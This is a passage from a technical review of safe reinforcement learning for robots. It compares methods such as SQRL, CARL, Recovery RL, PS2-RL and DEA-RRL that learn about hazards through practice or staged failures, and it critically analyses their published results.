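The working version also departs from the theory in how it trains the critic. The continuation policy in the theory is the filtered one, but the working version computes the critic's targets with next actions from the unfiltered policy, because early in training the critic rated most actions as likely to fail and rejected many that were safe and useful. The assumed continuation is therefore riskier than the behaviour the agent will follow, which tends to raise the risk estimates.

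The discount lowers the scores. SQRL's default discount is 0.7, so a fall that is certain to happen in seven steps gets a score of 0.7⁷, or about 0.08, which is below the default threshold of 0.1. The filter reacts to such a fall only when it is at most six steps away, which is early enough if the robot can still save itself at that point.

### What the critic prevented

Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL on three simulated tasks. In the first, an agent has to reach a goal while random noise disturbs its movements. The short route is a narrow bridge between two pits of lava, and a longer route goes around them. All the methods eventually performed well, but only SQRL was safe while learning, with a fall rate of about 1 per cent.

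In the second task, Minitaur, a four-legged robot, practised walking at 0.3 metres per second and then had to learn to move at 0.4. SQRL fell about 5 per cent of the time while learning the faster gait, and plain SAC fell about three times as often. The new task lasted 500,000 steps with at most 500 steps per episode, so it had at least 1,000 episodes. If the 5 per cent is a share of episodes, SQRL still fell about 50 times or more, which could be too many for a real robot.

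In the third task, a five-fingered hand practised rotating a cube by a quarter turn and then had to rotate it an eighth of a turn further. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method, but plain SAC performed the task better. The researchers attribute SQRL's weaker performance to excessive caution.

All the baselines had practised too, so these figures measure the contribution of the critic, not the practice phase. The baselines included plain SAC, three earlier methods for cautious or constrained learning, and a method that started from SQRL's own practised policy and subtracted the critic's risk estimate from the reward without filtering any actions.

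The researchers also compared two risk thresholds on the bridge task. At 0.05, the agent took the long way around the lava, and at 0.2 it went straight between the pits. The behaviour was consistent over several trials, but this was a qualitative test of two settings. Raising the threshold also gives the agent less warning. With this task's listed discount of 0.65, when a fall is certain, the filter reacts from six steps away at a threshold of 0.05 but only from three at 0.2.

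### Practising in many environments

SQRL's agent practises on one version of its robot. In *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) varied the practice environment so that the agent would also learn how much the dangers can differ. Their method, CARL, trains several neural networks to predict an action's results, including the chance of a catastrophe (their term for a violation). In one task, the agent drives a car around a corner, and the car's width changes between practice episodes. The agent isn't told the width, so its predictions for a tight turn have to allow for both a narrow car that clears the corner and a wide one that hits the edge of the road.

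During practice, the CARL agent plans only for reward. It simulates many sequences of actions with its networks, picks the one with the highest predicted reward, carries out the first action and plans again. In three of the four tasks, a catastrophe doesn't end the practice episode. The agent doesn't deliberately avoid or seek out danger, so the failures in its data come from random early actions and the pursuit of reward.

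In the target environment, the agent becomes cautious and scores each sequence as:

score = predicted reward − λ × predicted catastrophes

The catastrophe term depends on how many networks predict a chance of catastrophe above 50 per cent at each step of the sequence. If two networks out of five do so at one step and none do at any other, the term is 0.4. The weight λ is 10,000 times the number of networks, so the agent will give up almost any reward to avoid a predicted catastrophe. The networks keep training on both the practice data and the new experience, so the range of their predictions narrows as the agent gains experience with its new car.

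The most useful baseline, MB + Finetune, trained in the same practice environments as CARL for the same number of episodes. It also kept updating its networks in the target environment, but continued to plan for reward alone. The difference between its results and CARL's therefore measures the effect of caution after practice.

That difference was large in the driving task when the car was unfamiliar. The practice cars were between 0.05 and 0.1 units wide. With a car 0.2 units wide, only CARL managed the turn, and the other methods hit the edge of the road in nearly every episode. When the cautious and ordinary planners used identical networks on a car 0.15 units wide, the cautious planner drove more slowly and took the corner wide, while the ordinary one clipped it.

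The results on the other tasks were more mixed. In Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner practised with various joints disabled and then ran with a different one disabled. CARL had the fewest catastrophes and earned a reward of about 1,400, compared with nearly 1,200 for MB + Finetune. In a task where a robot hand rotates two balls in its palm, CARL dropped them less often than MB + Finetune at all six ball sizes and earned more reward at five. In CartPole, the practice poles were less than 0.8 units long. At lengths of 1.5 and above, nearly every method failed in almost every episode, and CARL's only advantage was that it kept the pole up for longer. CARL also did slightly worse than its rivals in CartPole and driving when the target environment resembled the practice environments.

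These are averages over ten random seeds, and most tasks allowed only ten episodes of adaptation. The reward figures are for the best episode so far, so failures in other episodes don't lower them. The separate catastrophe counts are a better measure of safety.

A second version of CARL used no failure labels. It scored each sequence of actions by the average reward over the worst half of its predicted outcomes, a form of CVaR. This version reached a reward of only 750 in Half-Cheetah, and in the ball task it dropped the balls more often than MB + Finetune. Being pessimistic about reward was therefore a poor substitute for failure labels, though the two versions also differ in how strongly they penalise a bad outcome.

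More caution was not always safer. When Zhang and colleagues lowered each network's threshold for a catastrophe vote from 50 to 25 per cent, the car often did not turn at all, and it occasionally hit boundaries it had not encountered in practice. Raising the threshold to 75 per cent gave the best results for familiar cars but the most collisions for wide ones.

Like the SQRL experiments, these do not test whether the practice phase helps, because every baseline also had some practice. Two of the baselines used other learning algorithms and received far more practice than CARL, up to 1,500 times as many episodes.

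### Comparisons with agents that never practised

*Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) compares its method with learning from scratch. The method first trains a "guide" policy in a controlled environment that permits unsafe behaviour. The guide never receives the reward for the target task. It gets a bonus for moving to states unlike its current one and learns from the start to keep its safety costs under a limit, so it comes to explore widely without much danger. In the target task, the guide controls the early runs while a second policy, the student, learns from them. The student imitates the guide as long as its own behaviour is unreliable, and the guide's influence fades as the student improves.

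Two proposed measures compare an agent that has practised with one that starts from scratch. The "safety jump-start" is how much closer the practised agent's cost is to the limit in the first episodes. For example, if the limit is 25 and the average cost is 60 for the agent starting from scratch and 30 for the practised agent, the jump-start is 30. The second measure is how much sooner the practised agent's cost falls below the limit.

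Yang and colleagues report that their method solved the target tasks faster than learning from scratch, without violating the safety constraint. This supports separating hazard learning from deployment as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the practice phase, because the agent that starts from scratch also has no guide to collect its early data and nothing to imitate. The method also did better than adapting a pretrained policy. Since that policy had also trained beforehand, this advantage reflects how the guide is used.

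The claim about the constraint is also weaker than it sounds. The limit applies only to the average cost of an episode. Costs incurred while training the guide don't count, on the grounds that one guide can serve many tasks. The proof that a safe guide remains safe in the target task assumes that costs follow the same rules in both environments and that the practice limit was at least as strict as the target task's. These assumptions are reasonable when the target task only adds a new destination to a familiar environment.

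In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) used a separate safety policy instead of a guide. They tested it on a version of CartPole in which the cart must reach a given position, and a simulated drone that must fly to a given point. Both systems are unstable, so random actions, or even doing almost nothing, lead to failure, which means leaving the permitted area or tilting too far.

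The safety policy is trained in simulation for 2 million steps on CartPole and 2.5 million on the drone. It is trained only to return to a stable state, such as an upright pole with almost no movement. The simulator can start an episode in any state, so the policy can be trained on dangerous situations without having to reach them first. The researchers then freeze the safety policy and train a new policy to reach goals, for 500,000 steps on CartPole and 1 million on the drone.

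A switch selects which policy acts, using the worst 10 per cent of the outcomes predicted by the safety policy's critics. In CartPole, the safety policy takes control when it would need more than about 70 steps to return to a stable state, or when it would come too close to failure on the way. Control returns to the goal policy when the estimate for that policy's next action falls below 30 steps.

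The agent made at most 27 mistakes in any of its 12 CartPole runs and at most seven in any of its nine drone runs. Some runs had none. Episodes last at most 500 steps, so the worst CartPole run failed in no more than 2.7 per cent of its episodes. The baseline, SAC with a technique for learning from missed goals, ignores safety and made far more mistakes. But it reached 98 per cent of its CartPole goals, against about 70 per cent for the safe agent. Many of the goals the safe agent missed were near the ends of the track, where the safety policy repeatedly intervened. On the drone, the two had almost the same success rate, though the safe agent's results varied more.

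This baseline had no practice phase, safety policy, or switch, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of practice. The baseline also got no extra training to match the safe agent's practice, which on CartPole was four times as long as the task itself.

### Why some practice worked better

The experiment does contain a more direct sign that practice matters. For CartPole, Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues trained four safety policies with the same method and number of steps but different random seeds, then used each in three runs. One policy led to no mistakes in any of its runs, while another led to more than 25. The second phase was the same in every case, so the quality of what the agent learned in the first phase had a large effect on its later safety. Four policies are too few to show how often training will produce a good or bad one.

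In every CartPole episode that ended in failure, the safety policy was in control when the failure occurred, so the switch had detected the danger but triggered too late. Typically, the critics disagreed strongly just before the failure. The researchers conclude that the safety policy had too little training in states where the critics disagreed.

The safety policy could start its practice anywhere, but a reset determines only where an episode begins. From there, the policy heads back towards balance, so most of its experience comes from the states along the way. The researchers observed that the goal policy, which has a different aim, moves towards states that the safety policy seldom visited during practice. Varied starting points therefore do not guarantee practice in the situations that the task will produce. In 2020, Srinivasan and colleagues had listed unfamiliar inputs to the safety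 critic for future work. The 2025 analysis found that such inputs caused most of the remaining failures in a different two-phase system.

Changing the switch could not fully make up for these gaps. On CartPole, with both thresholds at 30 steps, no run had any mistakes, but the agent reached very few goals. With both at 70, it reached more goals but failed far more often. Thresholds of 70 and 30 were the best compromise on CartPole, but using a single value for both was safer on the drone. The researchers suggest directing practice towards states where the critics disagree, or letting the safety policy keep learning during the task, but they did not test either remedy.

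### Practising recovery with a known model

In SQRL, CARL and the switching method, an error made during practice can cause a safety violation later. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) describes a system in which a poor first phase should reduce performance instead. The system relies on knowing exactly how the robot moves.

The PS2-RL method starts with a small region that is provably safe. For a drone, this region is a set of states close to a steady hover, where a simple controller can keep the drone indefinitely. In the first phase, the agent learns a recovery policy that brings the robot back to this region from as many other states as possible. A recovery that takes N steps earns a reward of βᴺ, where β is a discount below 1, and one that breaks a safety limit on the way earns nothing. With β = 0.92, the reward for a safe return is about 0.66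 after five steps and 0.29 after 15. The policy therefore learns to avoid failure and to return quickly where it can.

In the second phase, a task policy learns while the recovery policy stays fixed. At each step, the system simulates the recovery from the current state and finds which actions keep a safe return possible. If the task policy proposes any other action, a final layer replaces it with the closest permitted one. A recovery policy that fails from many states leaves the robot less area to work in, but the robot never has to rely on a recovery that the simulation hasn't checked. Under the method's assumptions, the task policy is therefore safe from its first training step, however bad it is at the task.

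The first phase takes place in simulation, where the agent encounters dangerous states mainly because of where its episodes start. Training begins with easier starting states and moves on to harder ones. For the drone, which must stay below a ceiling, many of the later starting states are just beneath it by design. An episode ends when the drone reaches the safe region or exceeds the height limit.

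Yun and colleagues tested the method on a simulated vehicle in a lane and on a drone performing a vertical loop. Both had to stay as close as they safely could to a path that crosses the safety limit. One baseline replaced the learned recovery controller with a hand-designed one and kept the second phase the same. Only the learned hazard phase differs, so this comparison isolates its effect better than any of the earlier ones. The figures below summarise ten training runs per method, with 1,000 test episodes for each run.

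| | Hand-designed recovery | Learned recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes without a violation, both tasks | 100% | 100% |
| Vehicle: sideways error | 0.97 m | 0.53 m |
| Vehicle: speed error | 0.43 m/s | 0.80 m/s |
| Drone: position error | 1.34 m | 0.59 m |
| Drone: safe returns from states near the ceiling | 35.5% | 69.3% |

Learning to recover made these agents less restricted but no safer, since both versions were already perfectly safe in the tests. The drone could fly closer to the ceiling because it could recover from more of the states there. The vehicle's speed error rose, but the task's reward gave much more weight to its position in the lane.

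When the researchers switched off the final layer after training, the drone crossed the ceiling in all 1,000 test episodes, by about half a metre on average. The task policy had learned to rely on the layer's corrections rather than to avoid the ceiling itself. When they added the layer to a policy trained without it, the drone was safe but followed the path less accurately. Training with the layer reduced the position error by about 45 per cent. Both tests used only the best of the ten drone policies.

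Yun and colleagues also trained an ordinary single-phase SAC agent with a penalty of 1,000 for each step outside the safe area. It was safe in every vehicle test and in 99.9 per cent of drone tests. Its position error on the drone, 1.14 metres, was lower than with the hand-designed recovery but almost twice the error with the learned one. With a penalty of 1, the same algorithm was safe in only 1.8 per cent of vehicle tests and 47.3 per cent of drone tests. A well-chosen penalty can therefore produce a very safe finished policy on these tasks, but the agent learns from the penalty only by breaking the limit. The second phase of PS2-RL is meant to avoid violations even during training.

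The guarantee holds only if the model of the robot is accurate and its movements contain no randomness. If a real drone responded more slowly than its model, the system might approve an action by relying on a recovery that the drone could not perform. Yun and colleagues have not yet tested the method on hardware, and they leave uncertain dynamics to future work.

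## What do staged failures add before task training?

Engineers can cause accidents on purpose, record them, and train an agent on the recordings before it starts its task. In Recovery RL, the best-known method of this kind, skipping the training on recorded failures reduced performance far more than stopping the safety components from learning later. This result is more direct evidence for a hazard-learning phase than most of the practice experiments provide, but it comes from a single simulated task.

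### How Recovery RL works

Thananjeyan and colleagues stage their failures with simple scripts. In the navigation tasks, a script places the agent at a random position and steers it into the nearest obstacle. In another task, a robot gripper has to lift a red block from among other blocks without toppling any. A controller guides the gripper towards the red block and adds random noise to its movements once it is close, so it will probably knock something over. The recordings don't have to show how to complete the task.

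The agent trains a safety critic and a recovery policy on these recordings. The recovery policy learns to choose actions that the critic rates as low-risk. The researchers tested two kinds of recovery policy. The model-free kind is a network that maps each state directly to an action. The model-based kind learns to predict how the environment responds, simulates sequences of 5 to 15 actions, and begins the sequence with the lowest total risk.

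Once the task begins, a task policy proposes an action at every step. If the critic's risk estimate for that action is at or below the threshold, the agent carries it out. Otherwise, the recovery policy chooses the action. In the block task with model-based recovery, the threshold was 0.35, so a push with an estimated risk of 0.6 would trigger a recovery action, such as moving the gripper back. The critic and both policies keep learning from new experience.

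The recordings varied in size and number of failures. A transition is one recorded step, made up of a state, an action and the next state.

| Task | Recorded transitions | Transitions with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 |
| Navigation 2 | 8,000 | 778 |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 |
| Maze from camera images | 20,000 | 3,466 |
| Block extraction | 20,000 | 363 |
| Block extraction with a moving obstacle | 20,000 | 896 |
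| Surgical robot | 6,000 | 649 |

### Training on an action the agent did not take

When the recovery policy steps in, the algorithm records both the action the task policy proposed and the one the agent carried out. The critic and the recovery policy train on the action carried out because they have to learn its effects. The task policy trains on its own proposal, paired with the result of the recovery action. Thananjeyan and colleagues call this relabelling.

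Suppose the task policy proposes pushing the gripper forward, but the recovery policy moves it back 2 centimetres instead. The critic's data record the move back as the action that left the gripper 2 centimetres further away, while the task policy's data record the proposal to push forward. Both records are accurate because the switch is part of the task policy's environment. The block task gives a reward of −1 for every step until the gripper lifts the block, so the task policy can learn that this proposal wastes time. Without relabelling, its data would contain no result for the forward push, and the policy could keep proposing it. When the researchers removed relabelling, the agent rarely completed the task.

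Later work also suggests that a policy should learn with its safety filter in place. *FAITH* (2026) trains a task policy together with a learned safety filter. The policy earned less reward when training didn't account for the filter's effect on its actions. Safety also fell slightly, possibly because the policy proposed more unsafe actions.

The drawback of overriding dangerous actions during training is that the task policy never experiences the accidents its proposals would have caused. It may learn that a dangerous proposal is harmless, which is true only while the override is in place. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) reports an extreme case in which three agents, trained with SAC behind a safety filter, had to move among four obstacles and collided in 98.3 per cent of episodes once the researchers removed the filter. The paper attributes this to "action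 aliasing", in which a filter can turn several proposals into the same action, so the policy can't learn which of them were dangerous. The drone that flew through its ceiling when Yun and colleagues switched off its safety layer had depended on that layer in a similar way.

*Failure-Aware RL* trains the task policy on the recovery actions themselves instead of relabelling them. Its theoretical argument assumes that these actions are better for the task, on average, than the risky ones they replace. This assumption is more plausible here than in Recovery RL, because the recovery policy learns from demonstrations of good recoveries and the task policy can already roughly do the task. The paper doesn't compare this choice with relabelling, so it doesn't show which is better for an agent that starts with some skill.

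### What the published gains compare

Thananjeyan and colleagues ran each method ten times on each of six simulated tasks. They also ran three trials per method on a da Vinci surgical research robot, which had to use camera images to bring the tip of its instrument within 2 millimetres of a target without touching any obstacles. Their main measure was:

score = (task successes + 1) / (violations + 1)

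Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method in simulation and 3 times as high on the robot. The robot experiments compared it with only two other agents, one that ignored safety and one that adjusted a penalty on estimated risk.

This score rises steeply as violations approach zero. With 200 successes, an agent scores about 2 if it has 99 violations, 20 if it has nine, and 201 if it has none. A single violation would halve that last score. When two methods are both fairly safe, a small difference in violations can therefore produce a large ratio between their scores. The separate counts of successes and violations are easier to interpret. Recovery RL was among the safest methods on every task, and its success rate was similar to or higher than the next best method's on all of them except block extraction with a moving obstacle.

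Four of the earlier methods, including SQRL, also had a critic pretrained on the same recordings, so Recovery RL's gain over them reflects its separate recovery policy, not the value of the recordings. The researchers tuned the other methods' penalties, but they chose the critic's discount and the risk threshold to suit Recovery RL and used the same values for the other methods. This may have put some of those methods at a disadvantage.

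The kind of recovery policy also mattered on the two block tasks, where Recovery RL clearly beat the earlier methods with model-based recovery but did much less well with model-free recovery. The researchers suspect that planning several steps ahead makes up for some of the critic's errors.

In the basic block task, the recovery policy was in control for 95 to 98 per cent of violations, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy failed to prevent the accident. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was never in control when a violation occurred, so the critic had missed the danger. A high percentage doesn't prove that the critic worked well, because it includes cases in which the warning came too late for any recovery.

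### What happens without the recordings

To test the hazard-learning phase, the researchers ran Recovery RL on the basic block task without pretraining the critic and the recovery policy, and it performed much worse. When they kept the pretraining but stopped both components from learning during the task, performance fell much less. They published these results as a plot without listing the numbers.

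The first of these runs keeps the algorithm, task and switch the same and changes only whether the agent has a hazard-learning phase. But the agent without pretraining received no extra task experience to make up for it, and the pretrained agent's total excludes the staged violations. The agent without pretraining also started with an untrained critic controlling the switch, which might block safe actions and allow dangerous ones. A single-phase method designed without such a switch might have done better. The experiment is therefore good evidence that Recovery RL needs its first phase, but much weaker evidence that safe agents in general need one.

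The pretrained agent still performed well with 1,000 recorded transitions instead of 20,000, and got significantly worse only below that. If the smaller set had the same proportion of failures as the full one, it contained about 18 transitions with a violation.

*FAITH* supports the finding that safety components can stop learning once they are good enough. It froze a filter that its method had already learned and trained a new task policy through it. The new policy performed about as well as the full method in both test environments and was safe in at least 99.98 per cent of cases. However, the original filter had developed alongside a task policy, so the experiment doesn't show that the filter should come from a separate first phase.

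*Failure-Aware RL* applies Recovery RL's design to robot arms that already have some skill. For each of its four simulated tasks, the researchers collected 20 task demonstrations, 120 scripted recoveries from near-failures, and between 20,000 and 200,000 transitions containing failures. They produced the failures by adding noise to the pretrained task policy, so that they would resemble the mistakes it was likely to make during further training. On a real arm, people guided the robot into likely failures by remote control. Collecting all three kinds of demonstration took 30 to 60 minutes per task.

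During further training in simulation, the robot had 43.6 per cent fewer failed episodes than it did using the same underlying algorithm without the safety components. On the real arm, which trained for 50 episodes per task, failures fell by 73.1 per cent. The baseline had no failure data, no way to predict failures and no recovery policy, so these figures measure the combined effect of all three.

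The same paper compared its failure predictor, which simulates the next few steps with a learned model, with Recovery RL's critic. Using the older critic instead increased failed episodes on all four tasks, by 14 to 92 per cent. The increase was largest in a football task, where the ball keeps rolling after the robot kicks it. Even with the new predictor, each task had about 880 to 3,400 failed episodes over a million training steps, which would be far too many for most real robots.

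### When recovery gets in the way of the task

A recovery policy can prevent accidents but also stop the agent from achieving anything. In *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yuan and Ren (2023) describe this problem in a method they call TU-Recovery, short for "task-unaware" recovery because the safety components learn without information about the task.

TU-Recovery divides hazard learning into two stages. In the first, an agent moves at random among obstacles while a critic learns from its collisions. Accidents don't have to be scripted, but the critic tends to overestimate risk because its estimates are based on the agent continuing to move at random. In the second stage, a recovery policy learns to minimise the critic's risk estimates. Task training then uses the same kind of switch as Recovery RL.

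Suppose the robot's target is directly behind an obstacle. The task policy drives straight towards the target until the estimated risk exceeds the threshold. The recovery policy then backs the robot away, the risk falls, and the task policy drives forward again. The robot can repeat this cycle indefinitely without colliding or getting any closer to its target. Wang and colleagues found that this could happen even after both policies had finished training, but they don't report how often. The safe agent that Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues tested on CartPole had similar trouble near the ends of the track, where its safety policy kept intervening.

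The proposed remedy is to give the task policy an extra reward for agreeing with the recovery policy when the risk is high:

extra reward = α × f(risk) × (task action · recovery action)

Here α sets the size of the effect, and f rises from near 0 in safe areas to 1 in dangerous ones. The dot product measures how closely the two actions point in the same direction. If the recovery action is to reverse at full speed, (−1, 0), proposing the same action gives a dot product of 1, driving forward at full speed gives −1, and moving sideways gives 0. Near the obstacle, the task policy therefore loses reward for driving forward but not for moving sideways to go around it.

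Over five runs, TU-Recovery averaged 2.56 units of reward per unit of safety cost during training, compared with 1.32 for an agent that ignored safety. This baseline had no earlier experience of danger, no critic and no recovery policy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them. The extra reward increased the ratio only slightly, to about 2.67.

It had a larger effect on what the task policy learned. The researchers switched off the recovery policy after training and tested each task policy alone, averaging the results over ten runs. The last two rows use different versions of f.

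| Training method | Reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| No safety measures | 22.1 | 15.8 |
| TU-Recovery | 23.7 | 8.0 |
| TU-Recovery with extra reward, sigmoid version | 22.2 | 4.3 |
| TU-Recovery with extra reward, Gaussian version | 22.6 | 5.8 |

Even without the extra reward, the policy trained with the switch had about half the safety cost of the one trained without safety measures. By contrast, *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* reported a 98.3 per cent collision rate, so how much a policy comes to depend on its filter varies between systems. The extra reward reduced the safety cost further, but Wang and colleagues did not measure whether the robot got stuck less often. Using the extra reward without the switch during training was better than using no safety measures, but the switch was still necessary to keep the robot safe throughout.

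An intervention can also leave a robot in a state it doesn't know how to continue from. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) studies vision-language-action models, which control robots from camera images and written instructions, after training them on human demonstrations. Robots trained on ordinary demonstrations mostly failed once a safety filter had pushed them off their usual path. Demonstrations of several ways to do the task worked much better. In one comparison, two such sets achieved success rates of 60 and 50 per cent, against 5 per cent for ordinary demonstrations, even though they added only 50 demonstrations. The paper attributes the improvement to the varied demonstrations covering more of the states in which an intervention can leave the robot. The robots still needed the filter. Without it, the share of safe runs in familiar conditions fell from 100 per cent to 80 and 65 per cent.

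### Judging risk by the policy that will take over

Many interventions may be unnecessary. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that Recovery RL is too cautious because its critic assumes the wrong continuation policy. They compare it to a learner driver who has run off several narrow roads and concludes that narrow roads are too dangerous, although the learner could practise on them safely with an expert ready to take the wheel.

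Thananjeyan and colleagues define their critic for the combined behaviour of the task and recovery policies. But the critic trains on the recordings before the task policy has learned anything, so Zhang, Zhang and colleagues expect it to overestimate risk. Their method, DEA-RRL, estimates the risk of an action assuming that the recovery policy takes over immediately afterwards. Only a dead end, a state from which no policy can avoid failure, should then look dangerous.

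They prove that a suitable threshold can keep an agent out of dead ends if its critic and recovery policy are perfect and the environment has no randomness. Suppose every dead end leads to failure within five steps and the critic's discount is 0.9. An action that enters a dead end then has an estimated risk of at least 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. An action that avoids both failure and dead ends has a risk of 0, because the recovery policy can avoid failure from then on. Any threshold between these values separates the two kinds of action. Randomness removes this gap. If the robot can slip at any time, even the safest state has some risk, so the researchers use a small threshold in practice.

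The DEA-RRL experiments used Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks, and ended each episode at the first violation. The comparison included SAC, which ignores safety, and WCSAC, a single-phase method that limits the CVaR of its safety cost. Each table cell gives the average return after training, followed by the number of violations during training.

| Task | SAC | WCSAC | Recovery RL | DEA-RRL |
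|---|---|---|---|---|
| StaticEnv | 2.8 / 1,642 | 2.9 / 1,453 | 2.8 / 311 | 2.9 / 119 |
| DynamicEnv | 17.4 / 3,330 | 19.0 / 1,451 | 7.5 / 92 | 20.8 / 86 |
| PointGoal1 | 12.6 / 12,375 | 7.8 / 5,739 | 1.2 / 408 | 14.1 / 236 |
| CarGoal1 | 16.7 / 14,850 | 18.7 / 6,199 | 1.8 / 1,006 | 15.4 / 786 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 17.0 / 31,450 | 1.1 / 10,825 | 7.0 / 546 | 7.0 / 706 |

On every task, both pretrained methods had far fewer violations during training than either single-phase method. The pretrained methods also had a recovery policy, so pretraining was not the only difference. Their totals also exclude the violations in their recordings, half of which came from SAC training.

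DEA-RRL earned much more reward than Recovery RL on three tasks, with a similar number of violations or fewer during training. It was not always safer after training. On CarGoal1, the trained agent had a violation in 9.1 per cent of test episodes, compared with 4.3 per cent for Recovery RL.

Another test compared the two safety systems using the same task policy, trained with ordinary SAC on PointGoal1. Acting alone, this policy had a violation in 75 per cent of episodes and a return of 12.6. Adding Recovery RL's critic and recovery policy reduced this to 12 per cent of episodes, but the recovery policy controlled 55 per cent of the steps and the return fell to 5.5. With DEA-RRL's critic and recovery policy instead, there were no violations in 500 episodes, the recovery policy controlled 28 per cent of the steps, and the return was 10.6. Most of the return lost with Recovery RL on this task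 was therefore avoidable.

Changing the continuation policy accounts for only part of the improvement. DEA-RRL also trains its critic without relying on estimates for actions missing from the data. Changing the continuation policy in Recovery RL without this protection made it much less cautious, but it still intervened often and earned little reward.

TU-Recovery's results seem to contradict DEA-RRL's. Wang and colleagues found that a critic trained on random behaviour led to more reward and fewer violations than one that estimated the recovery policy's own risk. Differences in how well the training data covered failures could explain this. Their recovery policy learned by interacting with the environment, and as it improved, it would have had fewer collisions for its critic to learn from. DEA-RRL's critic learned from fixed recordings that included many failures. The experiments suggest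 collecting data with a reckless policy and estimating risk for a careful one, but neither paper tests these choices separately.

### How much failure data is enough

In *ConBaT*, Meng, Vemprala and colleagues (2023) varied the amount of failure data more systematically than Thananjeyan and colleagues did. Their method uses imitation learning, in which a policy copies recorded behaviour instead of learning from rewards. It also reverses the usual order by training the policy to drive first, then training a safety critic on both safe runs and crashes. If the critic predicts during driving that the next state will be unsafe, the system adjusts the steering slightly.

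The researchers produced crashes by randomly reducing the safety margin of an automatic planner. They labelled the early part of each run safe and only the final state unsafe. They left the stretch before the crash unlabelled because they couldn't be sure when the crash had become unavoidable. With the settings for their second simulator, a 110-step run has 78 safe states, then 31 unlabelled states and one unsafe state. Training also penalises the critic for sudden drops in its safety score, so that a falling score can warn of a crash in advance. When this penalty was too weak, the critic brought no improvement.

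Researchers trained the critic for a simulated racing car with different shares of the available crashes and tested each version on 128 runs. The full collection contained 289 crashes, some of which they set aside for evaluation.

| Share of crashes used | Collisions in 128 test runs |
|---|---|
| None | 128 |
| 5% | 7 |
| 10% | 5 |
| 25% | 2 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 100% | 1 |

About a dozen crashes were enough to prevent most collisions. Results for the larger sets differ by only a few collisions, which could easily be due to chance. The result in the first row is the same as for the original driving policy with no critic, so the large improvement from 0 to 5 per cent comes from adding the critic as well as the crashes.

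In a harder simulation, where a car used laser range readings to drive through an office, training the critic on 21 crashes raised the original policy's share of safe runs by 9 per cent. That beat almost all the other methods, and training on 106 crashes beat them all. But the critic also learned from thousands of safe runs, and the policy could already drive. An agent starting from scratch will make a wider range of mistakes and may need many more examples.

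A small number of crashes also does not guarantee safety in unfamiliar places. The racing car had no collisions on its training track or on one new track, but it crashed in 62 per cent of runs on another new track. Chauhan and Garg (2026) later reported in *BarrierFormer* better safety than earlier transformer-based methods, a family that includes ConBaT. They trained the policy on safe corrections so that it would not have to calculate them while driving.

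The kind of failure can matter more than the number. DEA-RRL started with a million transitions from SAC training, but the failures were very similar. It added another million from random behaviour to make the failures more varied, and kept only the last 100 steps before each violation. It did not report a test without the random data. Nakamura and colleagues did vary the kind of data in their experiment with the bag of sweets, and adding runs of the task policy reduced spills.

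Near-misses between several robots are particularly easy to leave out of the training data. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, a policy trained with one method had an 8 per cent collision rate without its filter when three agents shared the space, but with 16 agents there was a collision in every episode. The training data contained no near-misses in crowded spaces.

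## Can a change in risk appetite replace a separate phase?

An agent that starts out bold and becomes cautious later needs only one training run, with no practice environment or staged failures. In several experiments, such agents did better than agents that were cautious throughout. But the experiments mostly measured task success or the safety of the finished policy, and they did not compare a change in appetite with a separate hazard-learning phase. In one maze with a rare but severe hazard, an agent that gradually became cautious learned the safer route only when the researchers also made the hazard more common during training.

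### Learning the spread of returns

Ordinary value-based methods estimate each action's average return, while distributional reinforcement learning estimates how the returns are spread. Suppose one action always earns 5, and another earns 15 half the time and −5 the other half. Both average 5, so an ordinary critic would estimate the same value for both, but a distributional critic can also represent the difference in spread.

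Many of these critics describe the spread with quantiles. The 10 per cent quantile is the return that a tenth of outcomes fall below. The learning rule resembles the safety critic's recursion, with whole distributions in place of averages:

Z(s, a) has the same distribution as r + γ Z(s′, a′)

Here Z is the return treated as a random quantity. To learn a particular quantile, the training algorithm penalises errors unevenly. For the 10 per cent quantile, it penalises an overestimate nine times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size, so the estimate settles where nine outcomes in ten lie above it. Several of the experiments below use an implicit quantile network (IQN), which takes the quantile level as an input so that a single network can estimate any quantile.

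CVaR follows directly from such a distribution. Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, define it for a return R and a risk level α as:

CVaR_α(R) = E[R | R ≤ q_α(R)]

The term q_α(R) is the α-quantile, so CVaR is the average of the returns at or below that quantile. At α = 1 it equals the ordinary average, and smaller values of α are more pessimistic. Suppose an agent has to choose between two routes, each with five equally likely returns:

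| Route | Possible returns | Average | Worst two (CVaR at α = 0.4) | Best two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | −30, 10, 14, 17, 19 | 6 | −10 | 18 |
| Long | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |

An agent that judges each route by its two best outcomes takes the short route, while one that judges by the two worst takes the long route. Both can use the same learned distribution of outcomes, so an agent can explore boldly and then act cautiously in deployment without retraining. But the distribution still depends on the policy followed afterwards, so it may be wrong for an agent that behaves more cautiously than the one that produced the data.

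### Seeking high returns and seeking danger

The short route has both the best outcomes and the worst one. In cases like this, a risk-seeking agent that pursues high returns also runs into danger, so it collects the failures that a cautious agent needs to know about.

Suppose a third route runs along a cliff and has returns of −30, 5, 5, 5 and 5. Its best two outcomes average only 5, so a bold agent prefers either of the other routes and will rarely fall off the cliff. It would therefore miss a hazard that staged failures would teach it about. Missing it may be harmless, since Massiani and colleagues showed that an agent only has to know about the dangers its own policy would run into. But it matters if a gust of wind or a new task could bring the agent to the cliff.

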